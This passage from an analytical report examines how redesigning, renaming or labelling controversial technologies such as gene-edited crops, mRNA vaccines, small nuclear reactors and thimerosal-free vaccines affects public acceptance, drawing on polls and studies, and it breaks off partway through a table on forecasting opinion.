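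Opponents have since gone to court. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a lawsuit in September 2026, saying that there was no evidence for the law's reassurances and that "we don't know what it could do to people" (TASR's *PM Fico*). A German organic breeding association, Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, and others filed a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. The consumer group SAFE (2026) supports Slovakia's argument that all NGT plants are GMOs under the 2018 ruling and must follow the same rules. That argument looks weak on its own, because the court was interpreting a directive that lawmakers can change, and the new regulation still classes these plants as GMOs before exempting some of them. The claim that the exemption violates the precautionary principle may be more serious, because the EU's treaties include that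 principle. In Britain, the High Court in London ruled in June 2026 that the government acted unlawfully when it dropped mandatory labelling and traceability for gene-edited organisms, GMWatch reports.

Buyers may again matter as much as judges. The regulation requires labels on seed partly so that companies can keep their supply chains free of NGT plants. A supermarket or brewery could demand this in its contracts, as chip makers did with potatoes, but it would have to rely on paperwork because laboratories often cannot tell NGT plants from conventional ones. The regulation's preamble also calls for monitoring whether consumers accept NGT products once they are on sale.

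## mRNA vaccines: how a method in wide use lost political support

In 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, the US government spent billions of dollars to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly, and the first two that its regulators authorised used mRNA. In August 2025, during Trump's second term, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began to shut down 22 mRNA vaccine projects. Food companies and grain buyers had done most to stop modified potatoes and wheat, but in this case the US government, one of the technology's biggest early customers, withdrew its support. The technology has lost political support but is still legally permitted, and doctors in the United States and many other countries still give mRNA vaccines.

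### One method for many diseases

A human cell keeps its genes in the nucleus as DNA. To make a protein, it copies a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries the instructions out of the nucleus to ribosomes, the parts of the cell that assemble proteins. An mRNA vaccine supplies the mRNA directly. Manufacturers enclose synthetic mRNA in tiny droplets of fat, because bare mRNA would break down before it reached a cell. Cells absorb the droplets, and their ribosomes use the mRNA to make a viral protein that trains the immune system. This happens outside the nucleus, and there is no evidence that the mRNA alters anyone's DNA.

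Many older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, which manufacturers have to grow. Researchers used to tailor the process and the factory to each vaccine, and lessons from one often did not help with the next, according to allAfrica's *First mRNA Flu Shot Approved By FDA Bodes Well for Improving Drugs* (2026). With mRNA, they can change the sequence and keep most other things the same, including the fat droplets that carry the mRNA and much of the equipment. TIME's *The Next Chapter of mRNA* (2026) compares the approach of Moderna, one of the two main makers of mRNA vaccines, to writing new software for an existing computer. Each product still needs its own trials. Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common infection that can harm unborn babies, failed its final trial in October 2025.

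A bad reputation can spread between products that share a component. Someone who objects to injected mRNA, and not just to the coronavirus protein, has a reason to refuse mRNA flu vaccines and cancer treatments as well as COVID-19 vaccines. Gavi's *Cancer vaccines could be transformative, but misinformation threatens their potential* warns that false claims about COVID-19 vaccines causing cancer could put patients off mRNA treatments for cancer. Distrust may even spread to products without mRNA. When government advisers endorsed an mRNA flu vaccine for older adults in 2026, a doctor with more than 600,000 followers suggested that all flu vaccines would soon contain mRNA and urged people to avoid them, according to KFF, a nonprofit health research and polling organisation. Nobody has yet shown how many people refuse one mRNA product because they distrust another.

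### What Americans told pollsters

Most polls ask about COVID-19 vaccines rather than mRNA, although the large majority of American doses were mRNA vaccines. In early 2021, 29 percent of Republicans said they would "definitely not" get the vaccine, and many of them cited the new technology and possible long-term side effects, according to KFF's *Halting mRNA Research Could Deepen the Public’s Distrust and Uncertainty* (2025).

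The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W26 Vaccine Perceived Safety Items* (2026) contains the longest consistent series on perceived safety, with answers to the same question from four different years.

| Share of US adults | August 2022 | October 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine is safe | 73% | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| COVID-19 vaccine is unsafe | 18% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
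| Flu vaccine is safe | 85% | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| Measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe | 88% | 81% | 86% | 83% |

Almost all of the fall for the COVID-19 vaccine had happened by October 2023. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary sixteen months later, so his decisions in office can't have caused it. The other two vaccines, which contained no mRNA, also lost five points each over the whole period, so part of the decline probably reflects growing doubts about vaccines in general.

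The Annenberg figures do not separate the parties, but KFF did so in April 2025, and it also asked about mRNA by name.

| Share who say | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines are generally safe | 52% | about 32% | 15% | 32% |
| mRNA vaccines are generally unsafe | 3% | 18% | 23% | 16% |
| They do not know enough to judge | 45% | 50% | 61% | 52% |
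| They are confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe | 87% | 55% | 30% | 56% |
| mRNA vaccines definitely or probably change DNA | 13% | 33% | 37% | about 30% |

The most common response about mRNA was to have no opinion, even among Republicans. Many Democrats were confident in COVID-19 vaccines without being sure that mRNA vaccines were safe. They cannot have based that confidence on an opinion of mRNA technology, and may instead have relied on their doctors, their own experience or their party.

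Trust in the agencies that oversee vaccines shifted when the US administration changed. Between September 2023 and April 2025, the share of Democrats who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines fell from 88 to 70 percent, while the share among Republicans rose from 40 to 51 percent. Party loyalty probably explains much of this shift, although the agency had also begun to change its policies.

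The false belief that mRNA vaccines can change DNA has not grown steadily. In October 2021, KFF found that 21 percent of adults believed, or were unsure, that COVID-19 vaccines could do this. It later asked about mRNA vaccines in different words, so the later figures are not comparable. From April 2025 to May 2026, according to KFF (2026), the share who had heard the claim fell from 45 to 36 percent, and the share who called it "definitely false" rose from 24 to 31 percent. But the share of Americans who considered it definitely false that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus fell from 47 percent in June 2023 to 39 percent three years later.

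The partisan gap was still wide in early 2026, when about eight in ten Democrats told KFF they were confident that COVID-19 vaccines were safe for children, compared with three in ten Republicans.

Doubts about the vaccines have not turned most people against the scientists who develop them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that in February 2026, 69 percent of adults had at least moderate trust in vaccine scientists to act in the interests of "people like you". The figures were 72 percent for medical scientists and 70 percent for scientists in general, differences small enough to be due to chance.

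Fewer people take the COVID-19 vaccine than consider it safe. In a Pew survey from late 2025, reported in CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*, 13 percent of adults had received that season's vaccine and 59 percent did not plan to get it. Some of the 59 percent were afraid of it, but others may have thought they no longer needed it.

### The safety record

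The best-known serious harm of mRNA vaccines is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. It mostly affects teenage boys and young men, usually within a week of the second dose. By August 2021, the American monitoring system had received reports of about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17, or roughly one in 9,400. Among men aged 18 to 24, the rate was between 50 and 60 per million for both mRNA vaccines. Most of the young patients went to hospital, and the large majority had no symptoms by the time they left. Doctors do not report every case, so the true rates may have been higher.

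COVID-19 also causes myocarditis, and across the whole population it did so more often than the vaccines. But among vaccinated men under 40 in England, Patone and colleagues estimated 97 extra cases per million after a second dose of Moderna's vaccine, compared with 16 per million after an infection. In October 2021, evidence of physical harm, rather than public opinion, led Sweden and Finland to stop giving that vaccine to young men, and Sweden to stop giving it to young women as well.

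Later doses have carried a lower risk of myocarditis. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American vaccines, put the rate of myocarditis or a related inflammation for the 2023–24 versions at about 8 cases per million doses for people under 65, and about 27 per million for males aged 12 to 24. Severe allergic reactions follow about 5 per million doses. They usually begin within minutes, so clinics ask people to wait after the injection.

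A mid-2026 review in *The Lancet* concluded that protection against severe disease and death consistently outweighed these harms, including for pregnant people and those with weak immune systems, according to CIDRAP's *Comprehensive review affirms that COVID mRNA vaccines are safe, effective*. The review also found that the vaccines produce few of the long-lived cells that keep making antibodies, need very cold storage, and are expensive.

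Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that estimates of the deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds range from about 2.5 million to more than 14 million. The range is wide because researchers have to guess how many people would have died without the vaccines.

Between 2022 and 2025, evidence about the vaccines' harms became somewhat more reassuring, but the share of Americans who considered them safe fell by eight percentage points. The discovery of myocarditis does not easily explain the fall, because regulators announced it in mid-2021, a year before the polling series began. However, the benefit of another dose had shrunk. By 2023 nearly everyone had some immunity from vaccination or infection, so a healthy young man had much less to gain than a 75-year-old had in early 2021. Some people who told pollsters that the vaccine was unsafe may have meant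 that it was no longer worth the risk. The belief that vaccines killed more people than the virus cannot be defended in this way, since governments have recorded more than seven million deaths from COVID-19.

### The decision of August 2025

On 5 August 2025, HHS announced that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), its agency for emergency medicines, would wind down its mRNA vaccine work. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. BARDA ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, rejected or cancelled proposals from companies such as Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur, and removed the mRNA work from several other contracts. It let a few projects in their final stages finish but would start no new mRNA vaccine projects. The decision did not affect the department's other uses of mRNA, including cancer research.

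Kennedy's stated reason was that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He said the money would go to safer and broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, and HHS gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. These contain a complete killed or weakened virus, so they expose the immune system to many viral proteins instead of one or two. In theory, this makes it harder for a virus to escape immunity through a single mutation. But manufacturers have to grow the virus first, so these vaccines take longer to update.

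Jeff Coller, an mRNA researcher at Johns Hopkins, called the department's claims "factually incorrect". Kennedy had said that one mutation could make an mRNA vaccine ineffective. An immunologist told Science News anonymously that a mutation can weaken any type of vaccine, and that mRNA vaccines are easier to adapt. Coller has an interest in the outcome because he founded an association that promotes mRNA medicines, but the evidence mostly supports him.

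Kennedy had a point about infection, since protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months. But all injected vaccines, including whole-virus vaccines, produce few antibodies in the nose and throat, where the infection starts. Whole-virus vaccines did not protect better against severe disease either. During Hong Kong's outbreak in early 2022, two doses of the whole-virus vaccine CoronaVac were about 70 percent effective against severe disease in people aged 60 or over, compared with about 89 percent for Pfizer's vaccine. After three doses, the two were about equally effective.

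Evidence that appeared after the decision also counts against the department's reason. A CDC-led study estimated that the 2025–26 COVID-19 vaccine reduced emergency visits and hospital stays for the disease by at least half. KFF reports that Jay Bhattacharya, the CDC's acting director, cancelled the study's publication in the agency's journal because he objected to its method, and that it appeared elsewhere months later. *mRNA Reenters the Mainstream* (Trygstad, 2026) reports that Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine was 26.6 percent more effective than a standard-dose flu vaccine. For every 100 people who caught flu after the standard vaccine, about 73 would have caught it in an equally large group given the mRNA vaccine.

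### Did public opinion cause it?

When Kennedy announced the cuts, the reason he gave was about how well the vaccines work, and he did not mention public opinion. Bhattacharya, who also heads the National Institutes of Health (NIH), instead cited people's unwillingness to take them. He said in a podcast interview that month that distrust had made the mRNA vaccine platform "no longer viable".

The surveys only partly support Bhattacharya's claim. Four months before the decision, twice as many Americans called mRNA vaccines safe as unsafe, and half had no opinion. But among Republicans, more called them unsafe than safe, and a Republican administration might have cared most about those voters.

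Officials may also have influenced voters. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Kennedy said in July 2023, before he took office, that no vaccine was safe and effective. In April 2025, 73 percent of Republicans trusted him on vaccines, about as many as trusted their own doctor. The anonymous immunologist described a loop in which one official casts doubt on the technology and another then cites that doubt as proof that it will fail.

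Kennedy's own convictions are enough to explain the cuts, and no public evidence shows that polls prompted them. Public opinion could still have contributed indirectly by lowering the political risk. It may since have had the opposite effect. According to Scientific American, the administration was moving away from attacks on vaccines in 2026 after polls found broad support for vaccines among voters.

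### State bills and later federal decisions

Legislators in several states have tried to ban mRNA vaccines. In 2023, two Idaho Republicans introduced a bill to make giving one a crime, but it did not pass. A 2025 Minnesota bill would have classed mRNA injections as weapons of mass destruction. Montana's House of Representatives rejected a ban by 66 votes to 34 in February 2025, even though Republicans held 58 of the 100 seats. Many Republican legislators evidently thought that people who wanted the vaccines should be able to get them, or that a ban would drive away medical research.

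In 2024, Tennessee passed a narrower law that treats any food containing a vaccine as a drug. Researchers in California had been exploring whether lettuce could produce mRNA vaccines, so the law regulated a product that did not yet exist.

In May 2025 Kennedy announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, and in June he dismissed all 17 members of the agency's vaccine advisory committee. That August the FDA limited its approval of the updated COVID-19 vaccines to people aged 65 or over and younger people at higher risk. In January 2026 the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases for which it recommends vaccinating every child. A federal court has blocked Kennedy's attempt to overhaul vaccine policy, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

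In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, objecting to the vaccine Moderna used for comparison, but it reversed its decision about a week later. The agency's outside advisers voted unanimously in favour of the vaccine, and in August the FDA approved it for adults aged 50 and over. Coller told Live Science that he did not see the approval as a change in the administration's attitude to mRNA (*The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*). Scepticism about mRNA could still limit sales, according to Pecci (2026) in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*.

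### What developers changed

The cuts had more effect on which vaccines developers could afford to test than on the vaccines themselves. In May 2025 HHS had already withdrawn its funding for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine, including work on the H5 strains that cause bird flu. In December CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemics, agreed to pay up to $54.3 million towards the vaccine's final trial, a small fraction of the American award.

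In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage trials of vaccines against infections, because it could not earn back the cost without the American market. This is the clearest case of lost political support changing a developer's plans. Moderna also had less money to spend by then, since demand for COVID-19 vaccines had fallen far below its pandemic peak.

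Less mRNA work stopped in August than the list of 22 projects suggests. Moderna told CNN that it had no current projects with BARDA, and Tiba Biotech said its project did not involve mRNA. Another company on the list, Gritstone, had filed for bankruptcy the previous October. But a few projects were developing other ways to give the vaccines, such as an inhaled powder or a patch with tiny needles. These might have appealed to people who dislike injections, so the department may have ended some work that could have made mRNA vaccines more acceptable.

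Researchers expected the damage to spread beyond the cancelled contracts. Coller's association surveyed its members, and most said policies against mRNA vaccines would dramatically affect whether they developed new mRNA treatments in the United States. Coller fears that China will take the lead. These predictions come from people who want the policy reversed, and they do not show how many trials have moved abroad.

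KFF reported that the NIH urged researchers in early 2025 to remove references to mRNA from their grant applications. Some scientists may have changed only how they described their work.

### A vaccine becomes a therapy

Moderna and the drug company Merck were developing an mRNA treatment for patients after surgery to remove melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In 2023, the companies stopped calling it a "personalized cancer vaccine" and began calling it an "individualized neoantigen therapy".

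A tumour's mutations produce altered pieces of protein, called neoantigens, that healthy cells usually lack. Technicians find the mutations by comparing DNA from the patient's tumour and blood. An algorithm then picks up to 34 neoantigens that the immune system seems likely to recognise, and Moderna makes mRNA with the instructions for them. The mRNA is meant to train the patient's immune cells to attack any remaining cancer.

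Bancel (2023) wrote in *One Medicine for One Patient* that Moderna adopted the new name "to better describe the goal of the program". This is reasonable, since most people think of vaccines as preventing disease, and these patients already have cancer. In April 2026, MIT Technology Review suggested that the companies also wanted to distance the treatment from fears about vaccines. The magazine noted that the treatment still works like a vaccine, by teaching the immune system what to attack.

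The dates fit either motive, and both explanations may be true. Moderna and Merck had worked together since 2016 and had used the word "vaccine" for years, so the partnership alone does not explain the change. Kennedy was not yet in government when Bancel announced the new name in April 2023, but the announcement came in the middle of the period when the COVID-19 vaccine lost most of its perceived safety, and Moderna had an obvious commercial reason to avoid the association.

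The old name has survived anyway. TIME called the product a personalised cancer vaccine in November 2026, when describing Moderna's new Massachusetts factory for it. The Cancer Research Institute's *A New Milestone for Cancer Vaccines* also calls it a vaccine, and reports that it has succeeded in a final-stage trial. Patients who received it with Merck's cancer drug Keytruda went significantly longer without their melanoma returning than those who received Keytruda alone.

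## Whether redesigning a technology makes people accept it

Moderna and Merck renamed their cancer treatment without changing how it works. Breeders, reactor designers and vaccine makers have changed the product itself, partly in the hope that people would accept it. The best test would be to sell the old and new versions side by side and count what people buy, but companies rarely sell both. Most researchers instead ask people about products that are not on sale yet, and people's stated attitudes do not always match their behaviour.

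### Crops without foreign genes

Cisgenesis removes one feature that people object to, the gene from an unrelated species. In the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, interviewers described two ways of protecting apple trees from disease so that growers could use less pesticide. Thirty-three percent of Europeans thought that inserting a gene from another species, such as a bacterium or an animal, should be encouraged, and 55 percent thought the same about inserting a gene from wild apples. Both methods offered the same benefit, so the source of the gene probably explains most of the difference. Mentioning an animal may have widened the gap, though most modified crops on the market carry bacterial genes.

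Gene editing often adds no gene at all, but results vary on whether this makes people more willing to accept it. In 2018 Aaron Shew and colleagues asked people in the United States, Canada, Australia, Belgium and France about hypothetical CRISPR-edited and transgenic foods. Participants valued the two about equally, and both well below conventional food.

More recent publications report greater acceptance of gene editing than of genetic modification. *Beyond GMOs*, a 2026 review, concludes that people view edited crops without foreign genes more favourably than transgenic ones. *Social aspects of crop genome editing* (2025) describes a survey in which Canadians trusted edited food more than genetically modified food. According to *Heat shock-responsive genes in Brassica napus* (2026), about 70 percent of people in South Korea are willing to buy edited food, a higher share than for genetically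 modified food. All of these findings concern stated attitudes.

Part of genome editing's advantage may come from its name. *Genome-Edited Fish in the Field* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated genome editing more favourably when researchers called it "precision breeding" or "DNA editing" instead of "genetic engineering". If much of the advantage comes from a new name, it could fade as the public learns more about the dispute. European campaigners already call edited crops "new GMOs".

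The benefit to the buyer seems to matter at least as much as the method. *The influence of GMO media strategies on public perceptions* (2026) surveyed about 330 people in southern Ontario about CRISPR crops. Only 30 percent would eat them if they cost the same as conventional ones, and 42 percent were neutral. About 59 percent would buy them if they were cheaper, and 68 percent would eat them if they were more nutritious. With no change in method, a lower price raised support by about 29 percentage points, compared with 22 points for the wild-apple gene in the European survey. The two surveys are too different for a precise comparison, but breeders who want acceptance should probably consider what the crop does for the person eating it as well as where its genes come from. *Beyond GMOs* likewise finds that acceptance falls when a trait benefits only producers or large companies.

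There is little evidence from actual sales. Shoppers in Japan have been able to buy a gene-edited tomato since 2021. It contains extra GABA, a substance its developer promotes for lowering blood pressure. The company sells it online to people who already believe it is safe and useful, so its sales are weak evidence of how ordinary supermarket customers would react. Some Japanese consumers doubt its safety and want compulsory labels.

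### Smaller reactors

A small modular reactor produces up to 300 megawatts of electricity, about a third as much as a typical large reactor, and its builders would make many of its parts in a factory. Companies are developing these reactors mainly to make nuclear projects cheaper and easier to finance. Some also hope people will find them less frightening, particularly since many designs use passive cooling.

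American polls seem to support that hope. In a 2022 survey of people living near nuclear plants, 78 percent said they would accept a new reactor at the site and 86 percent said they would accept a small modular one. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports these figures and a May 2026 poll of 1,016 Americans, in which 70 percent said they would accept a small reactor next to one of their nearest nuclear plants. Bisconti's firm has done much of its polling for the nuclear industry, and the report gives advice on winning over undecided people. The wording of the 2022 questions also favoured the small reactor, which the pollsters introduced as "innovative" and "a new advanced alternative" without similar praise for the ordinary reactor.

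America's New Majority Project's *Most Support Building More Power Plants, But the Type of Plant Matters* has a similar problem. In this American poll, 46 percent supported a nuclear plant in their area, and 60 percent supported a small modular reactor after the pollsters gave them information about it. That information may explain some of the 14-point gap. Only 24 percent of the people in Bisconti's May 2026 poll had heard of small modular reactors, which suggests that many people in the first poll were judging little more than the pollsters' description.

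*Public attitudes towards small modular reactors* (Durdovic, Turcanu and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker preference in Europe, based on a 2024 survey of 3,223 people in Belgium, Spain and Czechia. Overall, 43 percent agreed that several small reactors made more sense than one large one. In Belgium 55 percent agreed, compared with fewer than 40 percent in Spain and Czechia. Almost a quarter of all respondents thought several small reactors carried a higher risk of accidents.

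The smaller design also raised a new objection. In discussion groups, even some supporters of nuclear power pointed out that many small reactors would need more sites, more security and more experts than one large plant. Other participants liked the idea of spreading jobs and investment over more regions.

Acceptance depended heavily on the site. Among people who wanted small reactors in their country's energy mix, Durdovic and colleagues found that 71 percent would accept one on the grounds of an existing nuclear plant, but only 32 percent would accept one within 10 kilometres of their home. The survey put this question only to these supporters, who made up 77 percent of the sample, so only about a quarter of everyone surveyed said they would accept a small reactor that close.

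In *Unpacking public support for nuclear energy*, Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli (2026) used an experiment to compare the size of a power plant with its other features. In spring 2025 they surveyed about 1,500 people in each of six countries: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland and the United Kingdom. Each person saw pairs of imaginary power plants and chose the one they preferred. The plants differed at random in nine ways, including size, distance from home, construction cost, price of electricity and who monitored safety. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a plant's chance of being chosen.

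People preferred smaller plants, but distance mattered more. They were much more likely to choose a plant at least 80 kilometres away than one within 20 kilometres. The price of electricity had the largest effect of the three features related to cost and emissions. The experiment could not fully isolate the effect of size, because it described every small fission plant as "modular" and every large one as "standard".

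These studies suggest that making a reactor smaller increases acceptance a little, and that cheap electricity or a better site may increase it more. They measure only what people say they would accept. The few small modular reactors in operation are in Russia and China, so there is little evidence of how residents elsewhere would respond if a developer applied to build one.

### Taking mercury out of vaccines

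Manufacturers had used thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, since the 1930s to stop bacteria from growing in vaccine vials. In 1999 US officials realised that some babies could receive more mercury from vaccines in their first six months than one federal guideline allowed. The guideline covered methylmercury, a pollutant found in fish, but thimerosal contains ethylmercury, which is considerably less toxic.

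That July the Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics issued a joint statement, which the CDC published as *Thimerosal in Vaccines*. They said there was no evidence of harm and that leaving children unvaccinated was far more dangerous, but they still wanted manufacturers to remove thimerosal "as soon as possible". A CDC notice the following year described this as a precaution and mentioned public concern about mercury. By 2001 manufacturers had stopped putting the preservative in routine vaccines for young American children, apart from some flu vaccines.

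Later studies found no sign that thimerosal had caused autism, which was the main fear. Denmark had removed it from all vaccines in 1992, according to *A Multi-Center Study on Sensitization to Thimerosal in North-Eastern Italy, 1997–2023*, yet autism diagnoses there kept rising. In 2003 Anders Hviid and colleagues compared more than 467,000 Danish children who had received the same whooping cough vaccine either with or without thimerosal. Those who had received thimerosal were no more likely to develop autism. In California, too, diagnoses continued to rise after 2001. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, rejected a causal link in 2004. Removing thimerosal therefore probably did little or nothing to make vaccines safer.

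The joint statement advised doctors that they could delay the first hepatitis B vaccination if the baby's mother did not have the virus. CDC's *Impact of the 1999 AAP/USPHS Joint Statement on Thimerosal in Vaccines* reports that hospitals stopped vaccinating newborns in response and that many did not resume. Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher, wrote in 2007 that some hospitals had stopped for all newborns, including those at high risk, and that a three-month-old baby in Michigan whose mother was infected died of hepatitis B. These reports describe how hospitals behaved, not how parents did.

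There is much less evidence about what parents thought. No national survey seems to have asked them the same questions before and after the removal of thimerosal. Between 90 and 93 percent of American toddlers received the measles vaccine each year from 1999 to 2009, so parents' behaviour hardly changed. That vaccine had never contained thimerosal, however, so its uptake is only a rough measure of general confidence.

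People still feared vaccines after the preservative was gone. In 2009 Gary Freed and colleagues found that a quarter of American parents believed some vaccines caused autism in healthy children. In September 2022, about three-quarters of parents who doubted the safety of their child's vaccines worried about the ingredients, according to *Attitudes toward COVID-19 and Other Vaccines*. Many also worried about children getting too many vaccines at once, which changing the preservative could not address.

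Removing an ingredient while calling it harmless can look like an admission of danger. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2022) says that the decision to remove thimerosal from vaccines sent mixed messages about safety. The change also failed to satisfy some critics. The 2006 conference talk *Vaccines, Thimerosal, and Autism in California* quotes Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accusing the CDC of "quietly discouraging" the removal. In July 2025, as health secretary, he adopted a recommendation against the flu vaccines that still contained thimerosal.

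None of this proves that the removal made parents more afraid. The autism scare had another source, Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent 1998 study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If officials had kept thimerosal and journalists had later discovered that babies were exceeding a mercury guideline, parents might have lost even more trust.

Bisconti's polls offer a weak parallel. In 2026 the firm showed people eight messages in favour of nuclear power, half of them about safety, and the share strongly in favour rose only from 30 to 33 percent. A year earlier, a graph showing that nuclear plants run more reliably than other clean sources had raised it from 29 to 44 percent. Bisconti suggests that the safety messages may have reminded people of danger. But a graph may persuade better than a list of slogans, and the firm did not test the safety messages separately.

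### Labels in Vermont

In July 2016, Vermont became the only American state to make manufacturers label genetically modified food. Many scientific organisations had opposed such labels, and some critics feared that shoppers would take them as a warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, found that opposition to the food instead fell by 19 percent.

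The study used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere over the same period. If opposition and concern had fallen by the same amount everywhere, the labels could not be the reason. The study combined 7,871 responses from five rounds of surveys, three before the labels and two after. The surveys used a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more opposition or concern.

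| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern in the rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Before the labels, Vermont's average was 0.625 points higher than the rest of the country's. Afterwards it was 0.344 points higher, so the gap had shrunk by 0.281 points. Vermont's score was about 7 percent lower than it would have been if the gap had stayed the same.

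The 19 percent figure comes from a model that assumes opinion in each place would have followed its existing trend without the labels. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, so the model compares the later surveys with a projected level of opposition that Vermont never reached. The result also depends heavily on the peak in March 2016. A year later, opposition in Vermont was almost the same as in March 2014.

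That peak may have had a temporary cause. Kolodinsky and Lusk point out that Vermont held no referendum on labels, so there was no campaign to sway voters. But after the governor signed the law in May 2014, officials consulted the public on the detailed rules while local groups campaigned. Congress was still debating a national alternative in March 2016. Opposition may have risen during these debates and fallen when they ended, regardless of what was printed on the packages.

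The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were that modified food was a health hazard. This is a problem if the same events affect the two measures differently, which they may. People in the comparison group could also see labels, because several large food companies began labelling their products nationwide in April 2016. The result barely changed when Kolodinsky and Lusk left out the states closest to Vermont, but this does not account for national labels.

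In supermarket sales data, however, Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2023), in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, found that the compulsory labels had no effect on demand. The data covered breakfast cereals, and many shoppers who wanted to avoid modified ingredients could already look for a voluntary "Non-GMO Project Verified" label. The public debate had a larger effect than the labels. Sales of non-GMO products rose in Vermont before the law took effect, and also in states that considered similar laws but never enforced them. Differences in awareness linked to this political activity explained 36 percent of the uptake of new non-GMO products.

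Earlier studies that asked about hypothetical purchases had led people to expect much larger effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, notes that people in such studies said they would pay on average over 40 percent more for food without genetically modified ingredients.

Both Vermont studies could be right, since people can feel calmer about an ingredient without changing what they buy. The labels do not seem to have caused the alarm critics predicted. Kolodinsky and Lusk think the labels may have given shoppers a sense of control. In an article by Wallheimer of Purdue University, Lusk also suggests seeing a label on a familiar brand may have reassured people. The surveys did not test either explanation.

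### Objections to the maker or the whole method

Some people object to whoever makes or runs a technology, and a new design cannot easily address that objection. In the experiment with imaginary power plants, people strongly disliked plants whose safety a private company monitored, but had no clear preference between national, European and international agencies. A government could remove this objection by putting a public agency in charge, but a company that wanted to monitor its own plant could not do so by making the reactor smaller. Similarly, the German citizens' jury opposed patents on edited plants. Companies could resolve that objection by giving up the patents, but breeders could not resolve it by choosing a different edit.

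Fusion replaces the entire nuclear reaction, so it can be used to test objections to nuclear power as a whole. A fusion reactor could not melt down and would produce less long-lived waste. In the same experiment, half of the people judged fusion plants and half judged new fission plants. Excluding neutral answers, they supported 73.5 percent of the fusion plans and 71.5 percent of the fission plans. Fusion is a far more radical redesign than a small reactor, but support for it was only two percentage points higher. Many people may not have recognised it as a redesign, since 27 percent did not know that fusion and fission were different.

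Opinions of the old technology also seem to carry over to the new one. *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* cites a study in which people's attitudes to fission were the strongest predictor of their support for fusion. Changing the name may not prevent this. Biten Butorac and colleagues also compared the terms "fusion" and "nuclear fusion" and found no significant difference in support, although another study found that "fusion energy" brought more positive words to mind.

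However, only 3.8 percent of people in the experiment opposed all six nuclear plants they saw, and 60 percent opposed none. Respondents could also give a neutral answer, so some may have had doubts they did not express. Still, a designer would have had reason to look for a version that more of them liked.

Opponents of genetically modified food seem harder to win over, since more than 80 percent of them in the United States, Germany and France said that risks and benefits made no difference to their view. The surveys did not ask them about a cisgenic apple, which is engineered using only genes from apples or plants that apples can breed with. If many of them would accept one, they may object to foreign genes rather than to genetic engineering in general.

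Golden Rice was designed to avoid several common objections to genetically modified crops. Genes from maize and a soil bacterium make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, so it offers a direct benefit to poor people whose diets lack the vitamin. Its developers arranged free licences for small farmers, who may also save the seed. The Philippines approved it for cultivation in 2021, but Greenpeace and a Filipino farmers' network went to court. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific consensus on the rice's safety, a concern that free seed and better nutrition could not address.

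## How well public acceptance can be predicted

A reactor may take ten years to build and run for sixty, so most of the public attitudes that matter to its designers are future ones. Knowing current opinion lets designers avoid what people dislike now, but if nobody can predict future attitudes, designers who know nothing about public opinion are at only a small disadvantage.

### The forecast that nothing will change

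The simplest forecast is that opinion will stay where it is, and a more elaborate method is useful only if it predicts better. Sweden is a good place to test this because the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked people about the future of nuclear power every year since 1986. *Swedish Opinion on Nuclear Power 1986* (Holmberg, 2020) gives the results up to 2019, and *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen* (Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand, 2026) continues them to 2025. In 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, 12 percent of Swedes wanted to use nuclear power in the long term instead of phasing it out. The share reached 51 percent in 2008, fell to 26 percent in 2017 and rose to 54 percent in 2022.

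If a forecaster had used each year's share to predict the share five years later, the 35 forecasts that can be checked would have missed by an average of 10 percentage points. Over ten years, the average miss would have been 16 points. Gallup's American series has gaps, so only seven such forecasts can be checked over five years and eight over ten. Both sets miss by about 7 points on average, and sampling error explains perhaps two or three of those points.

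Someone who had never seen a poll might assume that half the population was in favour. The table compares the average errors of the two forecasts, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Sweden, 5 years | Sweden, 10 years | US, 5 years | US, 10 years |
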